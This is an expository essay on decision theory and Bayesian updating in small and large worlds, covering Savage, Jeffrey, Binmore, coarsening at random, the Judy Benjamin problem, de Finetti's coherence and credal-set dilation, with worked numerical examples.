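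Gaifman and Liu also show that Savage needed far fewer events than he thought. He assumed that any infinite sequence of events could be combined into a single event, which makes the collection of events uncountable. They drop this assumption and build a countable system by starting with finitely many states and splitting them repeatedly, as if to account for features the original states left out. Their changes don't remove the problem with small-world probabilities, because Jones still gets 75% if he uses owning the convertible and having no car as his two constant acts.

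### Jeffrey's alternative

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a theory in which acts, states and consequences are all propositions, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved its main theorem. Every proposition that the person considers possible has both a probability and a value. For an act A and any partition B₁, …, Bₙ, the value of the act is

V(A) = Σ V(A and Bᵢ) × P(Bᵢ | A)

Suppose Jones buys the convertible, and the four combinations of weather and travel are then equally probable. They have the following values:

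| | Long road trip | No trip |
|---|---|---|
| Sunny summer | 5 | 1 |
| No sunny summer | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The average of the four is 2. If Jones distinguishes only between kinds of weather, the cells are worth 3 and 1, which again average 2. If he distinguishes only between going on a trip and staying at home, they are worth 3.25 and 0.75, and the average is still 2.

The result is the same on every partition because the value of a cell is an average over worlds. In V(A and Bᵢ), each world w has a weight of P(w | A and Bᵢ). Multiplying this by P(Bᵢ | A) gives P(w | A), which doesn't depend on the partition, so the total is always Σ V(w) × P(w | A).

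Jeffrey's theory also allows a prize to be worth different amounts in different states. The raffle ticket is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, and the chance of a sunny summer remains 50%. Joyce (1999), in *Evidential Decision Theory*, calls this a "neat solution to the problem of small worlds", and adds that Bolker's theorem needs no constant acts.

However, the solution assumes that people have the right average for each cell. If Jones considers only the weather, he has to value "I buy the convertible and the summer is sunny" at 3, which requires him to give the road trip its proper weight even though it isn't on his list. If he pictures only the trip, he will value it at 5, and so value the car at 3 instead of 2. The averages depend on the same within-cell weights that a coarse hypothesis needs in order to have a likelihood. These weights can also differ between acts, for example if Jones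 is less likely to take a long trip without the convertible.

Another drawback is that preferences no longer determine a unique set of probabilities. Suppose B and its opposite each have a probability of 50%, and their values are 1 and −1. We can multiply the probability of every proposition by 1 + V/2, where V is its value, and divide its value by the same number. B then has a probability of 75% and a value of 2/3, and its opposite has a probability of 25% and a value of −2. As long as all the original values are above −2, this never changes which of two propositions is better. Jones can use his figure of 50% in Jeffrey's theory, but other people may not be able to work it out from his preferences.

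Jeffrey's framework is better suited than Savage's to a reasoner who is part of the world. In Savage's framework, "I will choose this act" is not a set of states, so it has no probability. His theory also requires people to rank every function from states to consequences, including absurd ones such as "nuclear war if it rains, an alien attack if it doesn't". Bolker objected that it is unreasonable to ask people for preferences about things they think cannot happen. Jeffrey's theory treats "I will buy the convertible" like any other proposition and lets people leave out whatever they consider impossible, but it doesn't resolve the paradox of self-prediction.

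### Evidence and effects

Jeffrey's formula uses P(Bᵢ | A), the probability of a state given that the person performs the act. This can make an act look bad merely because it is a sign of something bad. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both smoking and cancer, and 80% of smokers have the gene compared with 20% of non-smokers. Having the gene has a value of −10, and the pleasure of smoking has a value of 1. By Jeffrey's formula, smoking has a value of 1 − 8 = −7 and not smoking has a value of −2. Yet smoking is better by 1 whether or not a person has the gene.

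Because of cases like this, Joyce rejects Jeffrey's theory as a theory of choice but keeps it as a theory of how to value propositions. He thinks it has people evaluate their acts from the wrong standpoint. Joyce's *Decision Problems* (1999), an earlier chapter of the same book, combines Savage's framework with Jeffrey's by distinguishing acts, states and outcomes, as Savage does, while treating all three as propositions.

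*Causal decision theory* evaluates acts by their expected effects. The philosopher David Lewis's version uses probabilities that don't depend on the act, and it works only on suitable partitions. For example, an athlete who hates practising might consider just two states, playing well and playing badly. Practising is worse in each, so he concludes that he should never practise, overlooking that practice affects how well he plays. According to *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Lewis called a partition *rich* if, given the act and the state, more information about what depends on the act would not change the value. Such a partition may have to be very fine.

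Causal decision theory can also give the same answer on every partition. It can replace P(w | A) with the probability of w on the supposition that the person does A, where the supposition changes only what the act would affect. The earlier proof still works if people use these probabilities both within cells and across them. If the smoker has a 50% chance of having the gene, smoking is now worth 1 − 5 = −4 and not smoking is worth −5.

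### Binmore's large worlds

The economist Ken Binmore uses the term "small world" more restrictively. *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a small world as one in which it is always feasible to consider every possibility before deciding. In a large world, some possibilities can't be dealt with until they arise. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) argues that Bayesian decision theory is uniquely rational only in small worlds.

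Binmore's argument concerns where a prior comes from. Savage's postulates require consistency, and on Binmore's reading people achieve it through a long process of revision. They imagine each way the evidence might turn out, ask what they would then believe, and adjust their answers until they are consistent. A single prior can then summarise all these posteriors, so Bayes' rule merely saves people from remembering them. Savage revised some of his own choices in this spirit after learning from the economist Maurice Allais that they were inconsistent.

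In a large world, nobody can finish this process. An event may have implications that a person had not thought through, and thinking them through may change their mind in a way that conditioning on the old prior would not. Binmore remarks that nobody would expect Isaac Newton to have considered whether a photon might be in two places at once. He compares using Savage's axioms everywhere to using Euclid's geometry on a globe, where the angles of a small triangle add up to almost exactly 180 degrees but those of a large one can add up to far more. For large worlds, he proposes giving some events a lower and an upper probability instead of a single number.

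Binmore cites Savage's words "ridiculous" and "preposterous" in support of his view, but Savage was describing the attempt to plan an entire life in full detail. Savage's book also suggests that working in small worlds is not a special weakness of Bayesian theory. He says that almost every theory of personal decision he knows is realistic only if people can isolate simple decisions from the grand one. Preparing for the worst, for instance, also requires a list of what might go wrong.

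That reply doesn't answer Binmore's main objection, which is to the claim that rational learning is always Bayesian updating. Someone can choose well within a small world, but Bayes' rule gives no guidance when something happens that was not among that world's states. Binmore doesn't object to Bayesian methods in game theory, or to statisticians using priors that have worked well in similar problems.

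Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, Decisions and Large Worlds*, distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty that don't fit a small world. People may be unable to settle on one set of probabilities, may not know what an act would lead to in a given state, or may have an incomplete list of states. Savage's method of splitting states can deal with unknown consequences if people can list the possibilities, but it can't account for possibilities nobody has thought of. The number of states also grows quickly. Three acts that could each have any of ten consequences require 1,000 states, one for each combination.

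Bradley regards Bayesian theory as inapplicable, not false, when people cannot frame a decision in the required way. Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, sees even a successful application as an argument by analogy. People construct the small world, and the analysis compares their decision to a gambler's in a game of chance. The comparison may be poor. The number drawn in a lottery normally does not affect what the prize is worth, but a person deciding whether to buy health insurance may need the money more in exactly the states in which the policy pays out.

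## Updating on a coarse partition

A reasoner can update the probabilities in a small world by conditioning, which works for coarse cells as well as fine ones, provided each cell has a likelihood. That likelihood is an average over the finer hypotheses inside the cell. The weights in the average change as evidence arrives, so a reasoner who tracks only the cells can go badly wrong.

### Why the weights move

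Suppose a coarse hypothesis H contains the finer hypotheses h₁, …, hₙ. The probability that H and the evidence E are both true is the sum of the probabilities that each hᵢ and E are both true. Dividing by P(H) gives

P(E | H) = Σ P(hᵢ | H) × P(E | hᵢ)

The within-cell weights are the terms P(hᵢ | H). Once E has happened, Bayes' rule gives new ones:

P(hᵢ | H and E) = P(hᵢ | H) × P(E | hᵢ) / P(E | H)

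A finer hypothesis gains weight within its cell if it made the evidence more probable than the cell as a whole did. Otherwise, its weight falls or stays the same.

For example, suppose a reasoner is 50% confident that a coin is fair and 50% confident that it is biased. "Biased" covers two possibilities, a 90% chance of heads and a 10% chance of heads, and each has a prior of 25%. On the first flip, a biased coin lands heads with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, the same as a fair coin. A reasoner who keeps using this 50% for later flips, without tracking the two possibilities behind it, learns nothing from the results. Each outcome is then equally probable under both hypotheses, so even after a thousand heads in a row, the credence in "biased" and the forecast of heads on the next flip both stay at 50%.

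In the correct calculation, the first head is also no evidence of bias, but it changes the weights within the "biased" hypothesis, so the 90% coin now has 90% of the weight. If the coin is biased, the chance of heads on the second flip is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

| Flips so far | Weight of the 90% coin within "biased" | Chance that the next flip is heads, if biased | Credence in "biased" |
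|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| One head | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Two heads | 0.988 | 0.890 | 0.62 |
| Ten heads | almost 1 | 0.900 | 0.994 |

Two heads have a probability of 0.25 if the coin is fair and (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41 if it is biased, so the posterior for "biased" is 0.41/0.66, or 0.62. For ten heads, the two likelihoods are about 0.001 and 0.174. A head followed by a tail has a likelihood of 0.09 under "biased", which lowers the credence in "biased" to 0.26. The flips are independent under each finer hypothesis but not under "biased", because every flip is evidence about which biased coin it is.

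The reasoner can safely ignore the finer level if the evidence is equally likely on every member of the cell. The average then equals that common likelihood whatever the weights are, and the weights don't change. Suppose an assistant flips the coin in pairs and reports only whether the two flips in each pair matched. Both biased coins produce a match 82% of the time, and the fair coin does so 50% of the time. Someone who hears only these reports can treat "biased" as a single hypothesis with an 82% chance of a match, however many pairs the assistant flips. One match raises the credence in "biased" to 62%, and two matches raise it to 73%.

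The reports do leave something out. Someone who saw the flips would be 84% confident of bias after four heads but only 11% confident after two heads and then two tails, although both sequences consist of two matching pairs. And the reasoner has to go back to the finer level as soon as the assistant reveals how a flip landed. (Without any within-cell weights, the average is undefined, and the reasoner has only a range of likelihoods.)

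### The three prisoners

Evidence can be coarse too. In the three-prisoners puzzle, two of the prisoners A, B and C will die, and A thinks each is equally likely to be the survivor. The jailer knows who will survive. A asks the jailer to name either B or C as someone who will die, and argues that the answer can't reveal anything about A's chances, because at least one of the two is certain to die. The jailer names B. If A conditions on "B will die", two equally probable worlds remain, and A's chance of surviving rises from 1/3 to 1/2. It would rise by the same amount if the jailer had named C.

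Grünwald and Halpern trace the mistake to the choice of worlds. A used what they call a "naive" space, which distinguishes worlds only by who survives. A "sophisticated" space also includes what the jailer would say. Let α be the probability that the jailer names B if A is the survivor and the jailer can choose whom to name.

| Survivor | Jailer names | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | α/3 |
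| A | C | (1 − α)/3 |
| B | C | 1/3 |
| C | B | 1/3 |

When the jailer names B, only the first and last rows remain. A's chance of surviving is therefore

(α/3) / (α/3 + 1/3) = α/(1 + α)

If the jailer chooses at random, α is 1/2 and A's chance is still 1/3, as A argued. If the jailer avoids naming B whenever possible, α is 0 and A is sure to die. The naive answer of 1/2 is right only if α is 1, meaning the jailer always names B when there is a choice. But that jailer names C only when B is the survivor, so hearing "C" would mean that A is doomed, and no value of α makes naive conditioning right for both names.

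The Monty Hall puzzle works the same way. A contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a car. The host, who knows where the car is, opens one of the other two doors to reveal a goat and offers to let the contestant switch. The contestant's door corresponds to A. Staying wins with probability α/(1 + α), which is never more than 1/2, so switching is at least as good as staying however the host chooses which door to open. If the host chooses at random when both other doors hide goats, switching wins with probability 2/3.

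### Coarsening at random

Suppose someone receives a true report that the actual world is in a set U. Conditioning on U gives the right answer if and only if the report was equally probable in every world in U (ignoring worlds with a prior of zero). Statisticians call this condition *coarsening at random*. If it holds, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of every world in U by the same factor, which is what conditioning on U does. Forgetting the finer level of a hypothesis requires the same condition. In the puzzle, the jailer names B with probability α if A survives and with probability 1 if C survives, so the condition fails unless α is 1.

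Grünwald and Halpern prove that the condition is guaranteed to hold only when no two possible reports can both be true. If A had asked "Will B die?", the jailer could only have said yes or no, and A could have conditioned on either answer. A "yes" would have raised A's chance of survival to 1/2.

Coarsening at random can be impossible when reports overlap. Let γ_B be the probability that the jailer names B, given that B will die, and define γ_C in the same way for C. Under coarsening at random, each probability must be the same in every world where its report is true. If C survives, the jailer has to name B, so γ_B = 1. If B survives, γ_C = 1. If A survives, the jailer names one or the other, so γ_B + γ_C = 1. These equations have no solution. In general, when there are two possible reports and each sometimes occurs, coarsening at random can hold only if the probability that both are true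 is 0 or 1.

The condition is usually harder to meet when there are more possible reports, because each combination of reports that could be true together adds another equation. With n possible reports there are n unknowns but as many as 2ⁿ − 1 equations, so the condition often can't be met unless some of the combinations have zero probability.

One exception is a jailer who picks at random between the two doomed prisoners, even if A is one of them. Each doomed prisoner then has a 50% chance of being named in every world, so coarsening at random holds. If this jailer names B, A's chance of surviving rises to 1/2, because the jailer might have named A and didn't.

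This jailer could have picked any of the three prisoners at random, checked whether that prisoner would die, and started again if the answer was no. Grünwald and Halpern prove that every case of coarsening at random can arise from a procedure of this general type, in which someone chooses a question without regard to the answer, then either reports the answer or discards it and tries again. The chance of discarding must be the same in every world.

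The condition matters a great deal in medical statistics. Suppose a trial measures whether a drug lowers blood pressure, and some patients drop out before the final measurement. For them, the data rule out no outcome. If patients were equally likely to drop out whatever the drug did for them, the data are coarsened at random, and researchers can estimate the drug's effect from those who stayed. But if half of all patients improve, and 20% of those who improve drop out compared with 60% of the rest, then two thirds of the patients who stay will have improved, and researchers who count only them will overstate the benefit.

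Grünwald and Halpern mention a real study in which physicians judged that the drug affected the dropouts very differently from the others. They also cite a proof by Gill, van der Laan and Robins that, when there are finitely many possible reports, no pattern of reports can rule out coarsening at random. Researchers therefore need some other reason to believe it holds, such as knowing why people dropped out.

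### When nobody knows how the reporter chooses

A Bayesian who doesn't know α can put a prior on it. The answer then depends on the prior's mean for α, which is 1/2 if the prior is symmetric between B and C. Van Ommen, Koolen and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Probability Updating*, instead look for a forecast that limits the loss however the reporter chooses among true reports. In their game, a quizmaster chooses a rule for selecting true reports so as to make the contestant's forecasts as bad as possible, and the contestant chooses a forecast for each report to make them as good as possible.

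In Monty Hall, the contestant's best strategy is to assign probability 1/3 to the chosen door and 2/3 to the other closed door. One way to score this forecast is the *Brier score*, the sum of the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the truth, where lower is better. The forecast scores 8/9 if the car is behind the chosen door and 2/9 if it isn't, so its average is 4/9, or about 0.44, for every value of α. The naive forecast of 1/2 for each closed door always scores 0.5, so it does worse on average against every possible host. A contestant who knew the host's habits could do better than either. If α is 1, an informed contestant has an average score of 1/3.

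Van Ommen and colleagues also consider a fair die and someone who always reports either "1, 2, 3 or 4" or "3, 4, 5 or 6". After the first report, naive conditioning gives each of the four numbers a probability of 1/4. The robust forecast gives 1/3 each to 1 and 2, and 1/6 each to 3 and 4. After the other report, 3 and 4 again get 1/6 each. Under the robust forecast, an outcome has the same probability after every report consistent with it. Coarsening at random is the same condition with outcomes and reports swapped, since it requires a report to be equally probable in every world consistent with it.

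That condition always identifies the robust forecast under the *logarithmic score*, which penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Other scores can lead to different answers. Suppose one of the unchosen doors becomes two half-doors, each with a 1/6 chance of hiding the car, and the host always opens both halves or neither. If the host opens both halves, the contestant should still give the chosen door a probability of 1/3 under the logarithmic score, but about 0.38 under the Brier score. Under the Brier score, then, describing the opened doors more finely changes the recommended probabilities for the closed ones. Van Ommen and colleagues prove that the choice of score doesn't matter for a class of games that includes Monty Hall, as long as the score treats the outcomes symmetrically.

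They admit that real sources of information rarely try to be as unhelpful as possible. The robust forecast is a cautious choice for people who know nothing about the source, and anyone who knows something about it should use that knowledge.

### Jeffrey conditioning

Sometimes no report identifies a set of worlds at all. A person who glimpses a coin in poor light may become 80% confident that it landed heads without being able to say exactly what they saw. Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for such cases. If experience changes the probabilities of the cells U₁, …, Uₙ to α₁, …, αₙ, the new probability of any event V is

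P′(V) = α₁ × P(V | U₁) + … + αₙ × P(V | Uₙ)

Ordinary conditioning is the special case of Jeffrey's rule in which one cell gets probability 1. The rule assumes *rigidity*, meaning that the experience changes the probabilities of the cells but not the probabilities conditional on each cell, so P′(V | Uᵢ) = P(V | Uᵢ).

Suppose the coin is the one from the earlier example, with a prior of 25% that its chance of heads is 90%. That credence would rise to 45% if the flip were certainly heads and fall to 5% if it were certainly tails. After the glimpse, it should be 0.8 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.37. Rigidity is reasonable here because how the coin looks in bad light depends on which side is up, not on how often it lands that way.

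Rigidity fails if the reasoner uses "fair" and "biased" as the cells and the evidence is two heads in a row. If the reasoner correctly raises the credence in "biased" to 0.62 but keeps the old weights inside it, the forecast of heads on the next flip stays at 50%, when it should be 74%. The 90% coin was far more likely than the 10% coin to produce two heads, so the weights inside "biased" should shift toward the 90% coin.

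Grünwald and Halpern show that Jeffrey's rule agrees with conditioning in the sophisticated space exactly when the observation is equally probable in all worlds of the same cell, though the probability may differ between cells. This is another version of the condition under which the finer level can be ignored.

### Judy Benjamin

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen devised a case in which even the new probabilities of the cells are unclear. Judy Benjamin, a soldier in the Blue Army, is lost during a war game. She might be in Blue or Red territory, and each contains a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area. She gives each of the four areas a probability of 1/4. Her headquarters then radios that it can't be sure where she is, but that if she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters Company area, and she hears nothing more because the radio fails.

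Most people say Judy should still give Blue territory a probability of 1/2, which would leave 3/8 and 1/8 for the two Red areas. Jeffrey's rule gives this answer if she uses Blue and the two Red areas as her cells, but she has to supply the new probability of Blue herself.

A more general rule tells people to choose, from all the distributions that fit the new information, the one with the lowest *relative entropy*, a measure of how far it departs from the old one:

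Σ P′(w) × log(P′(w) / P(w))

The rule agrees with Jeffrey's whenever the information consists of new probabilities for the cells of a partition. In Judy's case, it raises the probability of Blue to about 0.533. She has to abandon her even odds within Red territory but can keep her odds within Blue, so moving some probability from Red to Blue reduces the total departure from her original probabilities.

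This happens for any odds other than even. Grove and Halpern (1997) point out in *Probability Update* that Judy might know in advance that she will hear some uneven odds, without knowing which. This raises the question of whether she should become more confident that she is in friendly territory before she hears the message. Van Fraassen joked that the rule has her engage in wishful thinking.

The popular answer also has a difficulty, which van Fraassen credits to Peter Williams. Suppose headquarters says that if she is in Red territory, she is certainly in the Headquarters Company area. This seems equivalent to saying that she isn't in Red's Second Company area, and conditioning on that would raise the probability of Blue to 2/3. If the probability of Blue stays at 1/2 for all other odds, it has to jump to 2/3 when the odds become a certainty.

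As in the jailer's case, the right update depends on how headquarters got its information. Suppose a scout searched Red's Second Company area and would have found her if she were there. Learning that she wasn't should raise the probability of Blue to 2/3. Now suppose headquarters instead consulted a flight plan, which shows which company's area she would be in if the plane had strayed into Red territory but has no bearing on whether it did. If the plan points to the Headquarters Company area, it rules out the same part of the map, but the probability of Blue should stay at 1/2. The updates differ because, if she is in Blue territory, the scout is certain to report that the area is empty, while the flight plan had only a 50% chance of pointing to the Headquarters Company area.

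Grove and Halpern treat the original message the same way, as a true statement about what headquarters believes, and have Judy condition in a space that includes headquarters' possible beliefs. They suppose that she starts with a uniform distribution over those beliefs, trusts headquarters, and knows that it would have sent a message of this form whatever it believed. Headquarters' probability for Blue is then independent of the odds it gives within Red, so Judy's probability for Blue stays at 1/2. They avoid the jump by reading even "certainly" as "with a probability extremely close to 1".

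Grove and Halpern acknowledge that they had to assume a lot. For example, what counts as "uniform" depends on which quantities one uses to describe headquarters' beliefs. They advise thinking hard about where information comes from before updating on it, and they doubt that any mechanical rule can make this unnecessary.

In *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem* (2011), Douven and Romeijn argue that Jeffrey's rule can solve the problem after all. *The principle of maximum entropy and a problem in probability kinematics* (2014) defends the relative-entropy answer. *Vasudevan on Judy Benjamin* discusses Anubav Vasudevan's interpretation of that answer as a form of charity, in which Judy assumes that her informant has left out nothing relevant.

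Grünwald and Halpern cite a proof by Teddy Seidenfeld that no sophisticated space makes conditioning agree with the relative-entropy rule in the Judy Benjamin problem. They prove a similar result for the simpler case where the information gives the probabilities of two overlapping sets. But the rule comes close to the result of conditioning when the information is an average over many repetitions of the same experiment.

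### Which changes of mind could be conditioning?

When someone's coarse beliefs change and nobody can say what they learned, it is still possible to ask whether conditioning could have produced the change. Persi Diaconis and Sandy Zabell answered this question in 1982. Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, restates and extends their theorem. A change from P to P′ can be represented as conditioning on some event in a larger space if and only if there is a number B such that, for every world w,

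P′(w) ≤ B × P(w)

With finitely many worlds, this requires only that no world goes from a probability of zero to a positive one.

Suppose a man wakes from a strange dream and his credence that a coin is biased jumps from 50% to 99%. No probability has more than doubled, so B can be 2. The proof adds an event E with probability 1/B, here 1/2, chosen so that "E and biased" has probability 0.495 and "E and fair" has probability 0.005. Conditioning on E then makes "biased" 99% probable. But E doesn't have to correspond to anything that happened, and the dream is still no evidence about the coin.

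Huttegger proves a more demanding result, that a person's possible posteriors can all come from conditioning on the cells of one partition if and only if the prior is an average of those posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of the cells. The naive prisoner fails this test because A's probability of surviving rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever name the jailer gives, and any weighted average of 1/2 and 1/2 is 1/2. The relative-entropy rule also fails if Judy is certain to hear uneven odds, since every possible message would raise the probability of Blue.

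Beliefs can pass the test and still be wrong. The reasoner who treats "biased" as a fixed 50% chance of heads passes, because a credence that never changes equals the average of its possible later values. Someone could also pass by becoming 99% confident of bias if an unrelated coin lands heads and 1% confident if it lands tails. In Huttegger's example, a person might end up in either of two states of mind, and in each is 90% confident of being in the other. A prior that gives each state 50% is the average of the two posteriors, but in either state the person is 90% confident of something false. Huttegger therefore regards the test as at best a necessary condition for rational learning, since it doesn't restrict what the events in the larger space are about.

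Grünwald and Halpern use a stricter standard. They fix the larger space in advance, including what the jailer would say in each case, and ask whether the simple calculation gives the same answer as conditioning in that space. Considered alone, A's move from 1/3 to 1/2 on hearing "B" satisfies Diaconis and Zabell's condition whatever the jailer's habits are, but it meets the stricter standard only if the jailer would always name B when free to choose.

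## Assigning probabilities to only some propositions

Conditioning and Jeffrey's rule both start from a probability for every world, or at least for every cell of a partition, but people often have far fewer probabilities. Suppose a commuter hears that there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, and knows from the railway's records that her train is late on 60% of days. She doesn't know how rain affects the trains. If A is "it will rain" and B is "the train will be late", she has P(A) = 0.7 and P(B) = 0.6, but no probability for "A and B".

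The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti thought people need to assign probabilities only to the propositions at issue. He held that a probability is a person's degree of belief, not a feature of the world. He began his treatise with the sentence "Probability does not exist", which *Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) takes as a statement of his method. *How to assess coherent beliefs* (2021) points out that the propositions given probabilities can be any collection. They don't have to form a partition, and someone who assigns probabilities to A and B doesn't have to assign one to "A and B".

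### Coherence and the bounds it sets

A partial assignment is *coherent* if at least one full probability distribution agrees with it. To check the commuter's assignment, let x be the missing probability of "A and B". The four worlds then have these probabilities:

| | Train late | Train on time |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | x | 0.7 − x |
| No rain | 0.6 − x | x − 0.3 |

They add up to 1 whatever x is, and none of them is negative as long as x is between 0.3 and 0.6. So the assignment is coherent, and it puts bounds on a proposition the commuter hadn't considered. It also implies that the probability of "A or B", which is 1.3 − x, lies between 0.7 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the general rule for "A and B":

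max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

By de Finetti's *fundamental theorem of probability*, if an assignment is coherent, the probabilities that any further proposition can have without making the assignment incoherent form an interval. The interval may be a single point. For example, if "it will rain" has a probability of 0.7, "it won't rain" must have a probability of 0.3. For a proposition logically unconnected with the others, such as "the next mayor of Vienna will be left-handed", the interval runs from 0 to 1.

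Reasoners can therefore start with a few probabilities and add others when they become relevant. In Savage's terms, they can cross some bridges when they come to them. Each new probability must lie in the interval that the earlier ones allow, but the earlier ones never have to change. According to *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity* (2012), de Finetti's followers could rely on a proof that probabilities can be extended in this way to any larger class of events.

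### Betting and natural extension

De Finetti justified coherence with bets. Suppose a person's probability for a proposition is the price at which they would either buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the proposition is true. If the commuter also gives "A and B" a probability of 0.2, which is outside the permitted range, a bookmaker can sell her a ticket on A for 70 cents and one on B for 60 cents, and buy a ticket on "A and B" from her for 20 cents. She pays $1.10 overall. If it rains and the train is late, she collects $2 and pays out $1. If only one of these happens, she collects $1, and if neither does, she gets nothing. She loses at least 10 cents in every case. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*.

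Nobody can make a Dutch book against a coherent assignment. Some full distribution agrees with all the prices, so under that distribution every combination of tickets has an expected gain of zero and therefore can't lose money in every world. Conversely, every incoherent assignment allows a Dutch book. *Constructive Probability* notes that financial theorists use the same theorem for market prices, where the Dutch book is a riskless profit for a trader.

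People who distrust arguments about betting can use a penalty instead, such as the Brier score summed over the commuter's three probabilities. If she had given the coherent probabilities 0.66, 0.56 and 0.24 instead of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, her penalty would have been lower in all four worlds. For example, if it rains and the train is on time, the penalty falls from 0.490 to 0.487. For every incoherent assignment, there is a coherent one with a lower Brier score in every world.

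De Finetti assumed that people would buy and sell at the same price, an assumption the statistician Peter Walley dropped. *Exchangeable lower previsions* (2009) explains that in Walley's theory, a proposition's *lower probability* is the highest price a person would pay for the ticket, and its *upper probability* is the lowest price at which they would sell it. At prices between the two, the person may decline to trade.

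Walley's *natural extension* finds the prices people have already committed themselves to. A ticket on "A and B" plus a dollar always pays at least as much as separate tickets on A and B, for which the commuter would pay $1.30, so the ticket on "A and B" must be worth at least 30 cents to her. It never pays more than a ticket on B, which she would sell for 60 cents, so she should be willing to sell it for 60 cents too. Her existing prices don't commit her to buy or sell at any price in between. *Independent Natural Extension for Infinite Spaces* (2017) calls natural extension "the most conservative extension" of the original prices.

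Prices can also be faulty without guaranteeing a loss. Suppose the commuter would pay up to 70 cents for a ticket on A, up to 60 for one on B, and at most 20 for one on "A and B". No bookmaker can use these prices to guarantee her a loss, but the first two commit her to paying up to 30 cents for the third ticket. *Symmetry of models versus models of symmetry* (2008) distinguishes avoiding a sure loss from coherence. Natural extension exists if and only if the prices avoid a sure loss, and the prices are coherent if natural extension leaves them unchanged.

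All the distributions that are consistent with a person's prices form a *credal set*. *Credal Learning Theory* (2024) constructs credal sets from lower probabilities in this way. The commuter's credal set has one distribution for each value of x between 0.3 and 0.6. It has the same mathematical form as one of Kosoy's incomplete models, but it represents everything the commuter believes about the rain and the train, whereas an incomplete model is one hypothesis among several.

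She could replace the set with a single distribution by assuming that rain and lateness are independent, which makes x equal to 0.42. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that choosing any single distribution goes beyond her evidence, because it assumes a particular relationship between the two events.

### Updating each member

The standard way to update a credal set is to condition each member separately, dropping any that gave the evidence a probability of zero. Three of the commuter's distributions show what happens when she looks out of the window in the morning:

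| P(A and B) | P(B) beforehand | P(B) if it is raining | P(B) if it is dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0 |

Before she looks outside, the probability of a late train is 60% in every member. If she sees rain, the members' probabilities range from 43% (0.3/0.7) to 86% (0.6/0.7). If she sees that it is dry, they range from 0 to 100%. Her opinion about the train therefore becomes less precise whatever the weather. Statisticians call this *dilation*.

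Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, trace dilation to what the reasoner leaves open about how the events are related. It requires some distributions in which each event makes the other more likely and others in which each makes the other less likely. In the table's first row, rain makes the train more punctual, and in the last row it makes the train less punctual. If the commuter knew that the two were independent, only the middle row would remain, and learning the weather would leave her probability at 60%. A much weaker judgement would still narrow the ranges. If she is sure that rain doesn't make trains more punctual, x is at least 0.42, so the range is 60% to 86% in the rain and 0 to 60% in dry weather.

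The philosopher Roger White made dilation look much stranger with a coin puzzle. White takes a claim X about which you know nothing. He writes whichever of X and "not X" is true on the heads side of a fair coin, and the other on the tails side. Paint hides which side is heads. The coin lands with X facing up, and the puzzle is how confident you should be that it landed heads.

The coin landed heads if and only if X is true, so a person's probability for heads is now whatever probability they gave X. If they have no opinion about X, their credal set contains probabilities for X ranging from 0 to 1. Their credence in heads was exactly 50% before the flip and now covers that whole range. The same would have happened if "not X" had landed face up.

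One objection is that seeing X can't be evidence about the coin for someone who knows nothing about X. Joyce has defended the reply that it is evidence, but the person doesn't know whether it favors heads or tails. Seeing X face up would make someone certain of heads if they were already certain of X, and certain of tails if they were certain that X was false. It is irrelevant only for someone who gives X a probability of exactly 50%, and a person who knows nothing about X has no particular reason to choose that number. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the credal set to a group of people with different opinions about X, who all start with 50% for heads but disagree after seeing X, although none of them has been unreasonable.

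White also appeals to van Fraassen's *Reflection Principle*, which holds that people's current credences should match what they expect their later credences to be. Someone who knows that their credence in heads will soon be the whole range from 0 to 1, however the coin lands, should apparently adopt that range already, which would make it a mistake to give heads a credence of 50% when the coin is fair.

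Defenders of credal sets reply that each distribution in the set satisfies the principle. A distribution that gives X a probability of 90% gives heads 90% if X lands face up and 10% if "not X" does, and these average 50%. The two ranges look the same only because they leave out which distribution gives which number. On this reply, the belief is the whole set, and the interval summarizes it only partly. Topey argues in *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* that Joyce's account together with the principle can still lead to inconsistent beliefs, so defenders of the account must either give a good reason to reject the principle or accept precise credences in White's case.

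Other replies try to explain the strangeness away. Hart and Titelbaum suggest that people have poor intuitions about learning an "if and only if" statement, even when all the probabilities are precise. That may apply to White's coin case, but the commuter learns only that it is raining, and her opinion dilates anyway. Pedersen and Wheeler think White and Joyce are each half right. They say that people who know one event is irrelevant to their estimate of another should build this knowledge into the credal set, which can prevent dilation. It is hard to see how this could work if the flip is independent of X in every member, because heads then stays at 50% only in members that give X exactly 50%. Pedersen and Wheeler say they offer their model of a similar puzzle mainly to show how flexible the theory is.

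The most practical objection is that dilation can give a reasoner a reason to avoid free evidence. The statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never makes decisions worse on average for a reasoner who has a single prior and maximises expected utility. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that dilation conflicts with this result. If the commuter judges bets by their worst expected payoff, she will pay 50 cents for a bet that the train will be late before she looks out of the window, but refuse the same bet afterwards whatever the weather, so she has a reason not to look.

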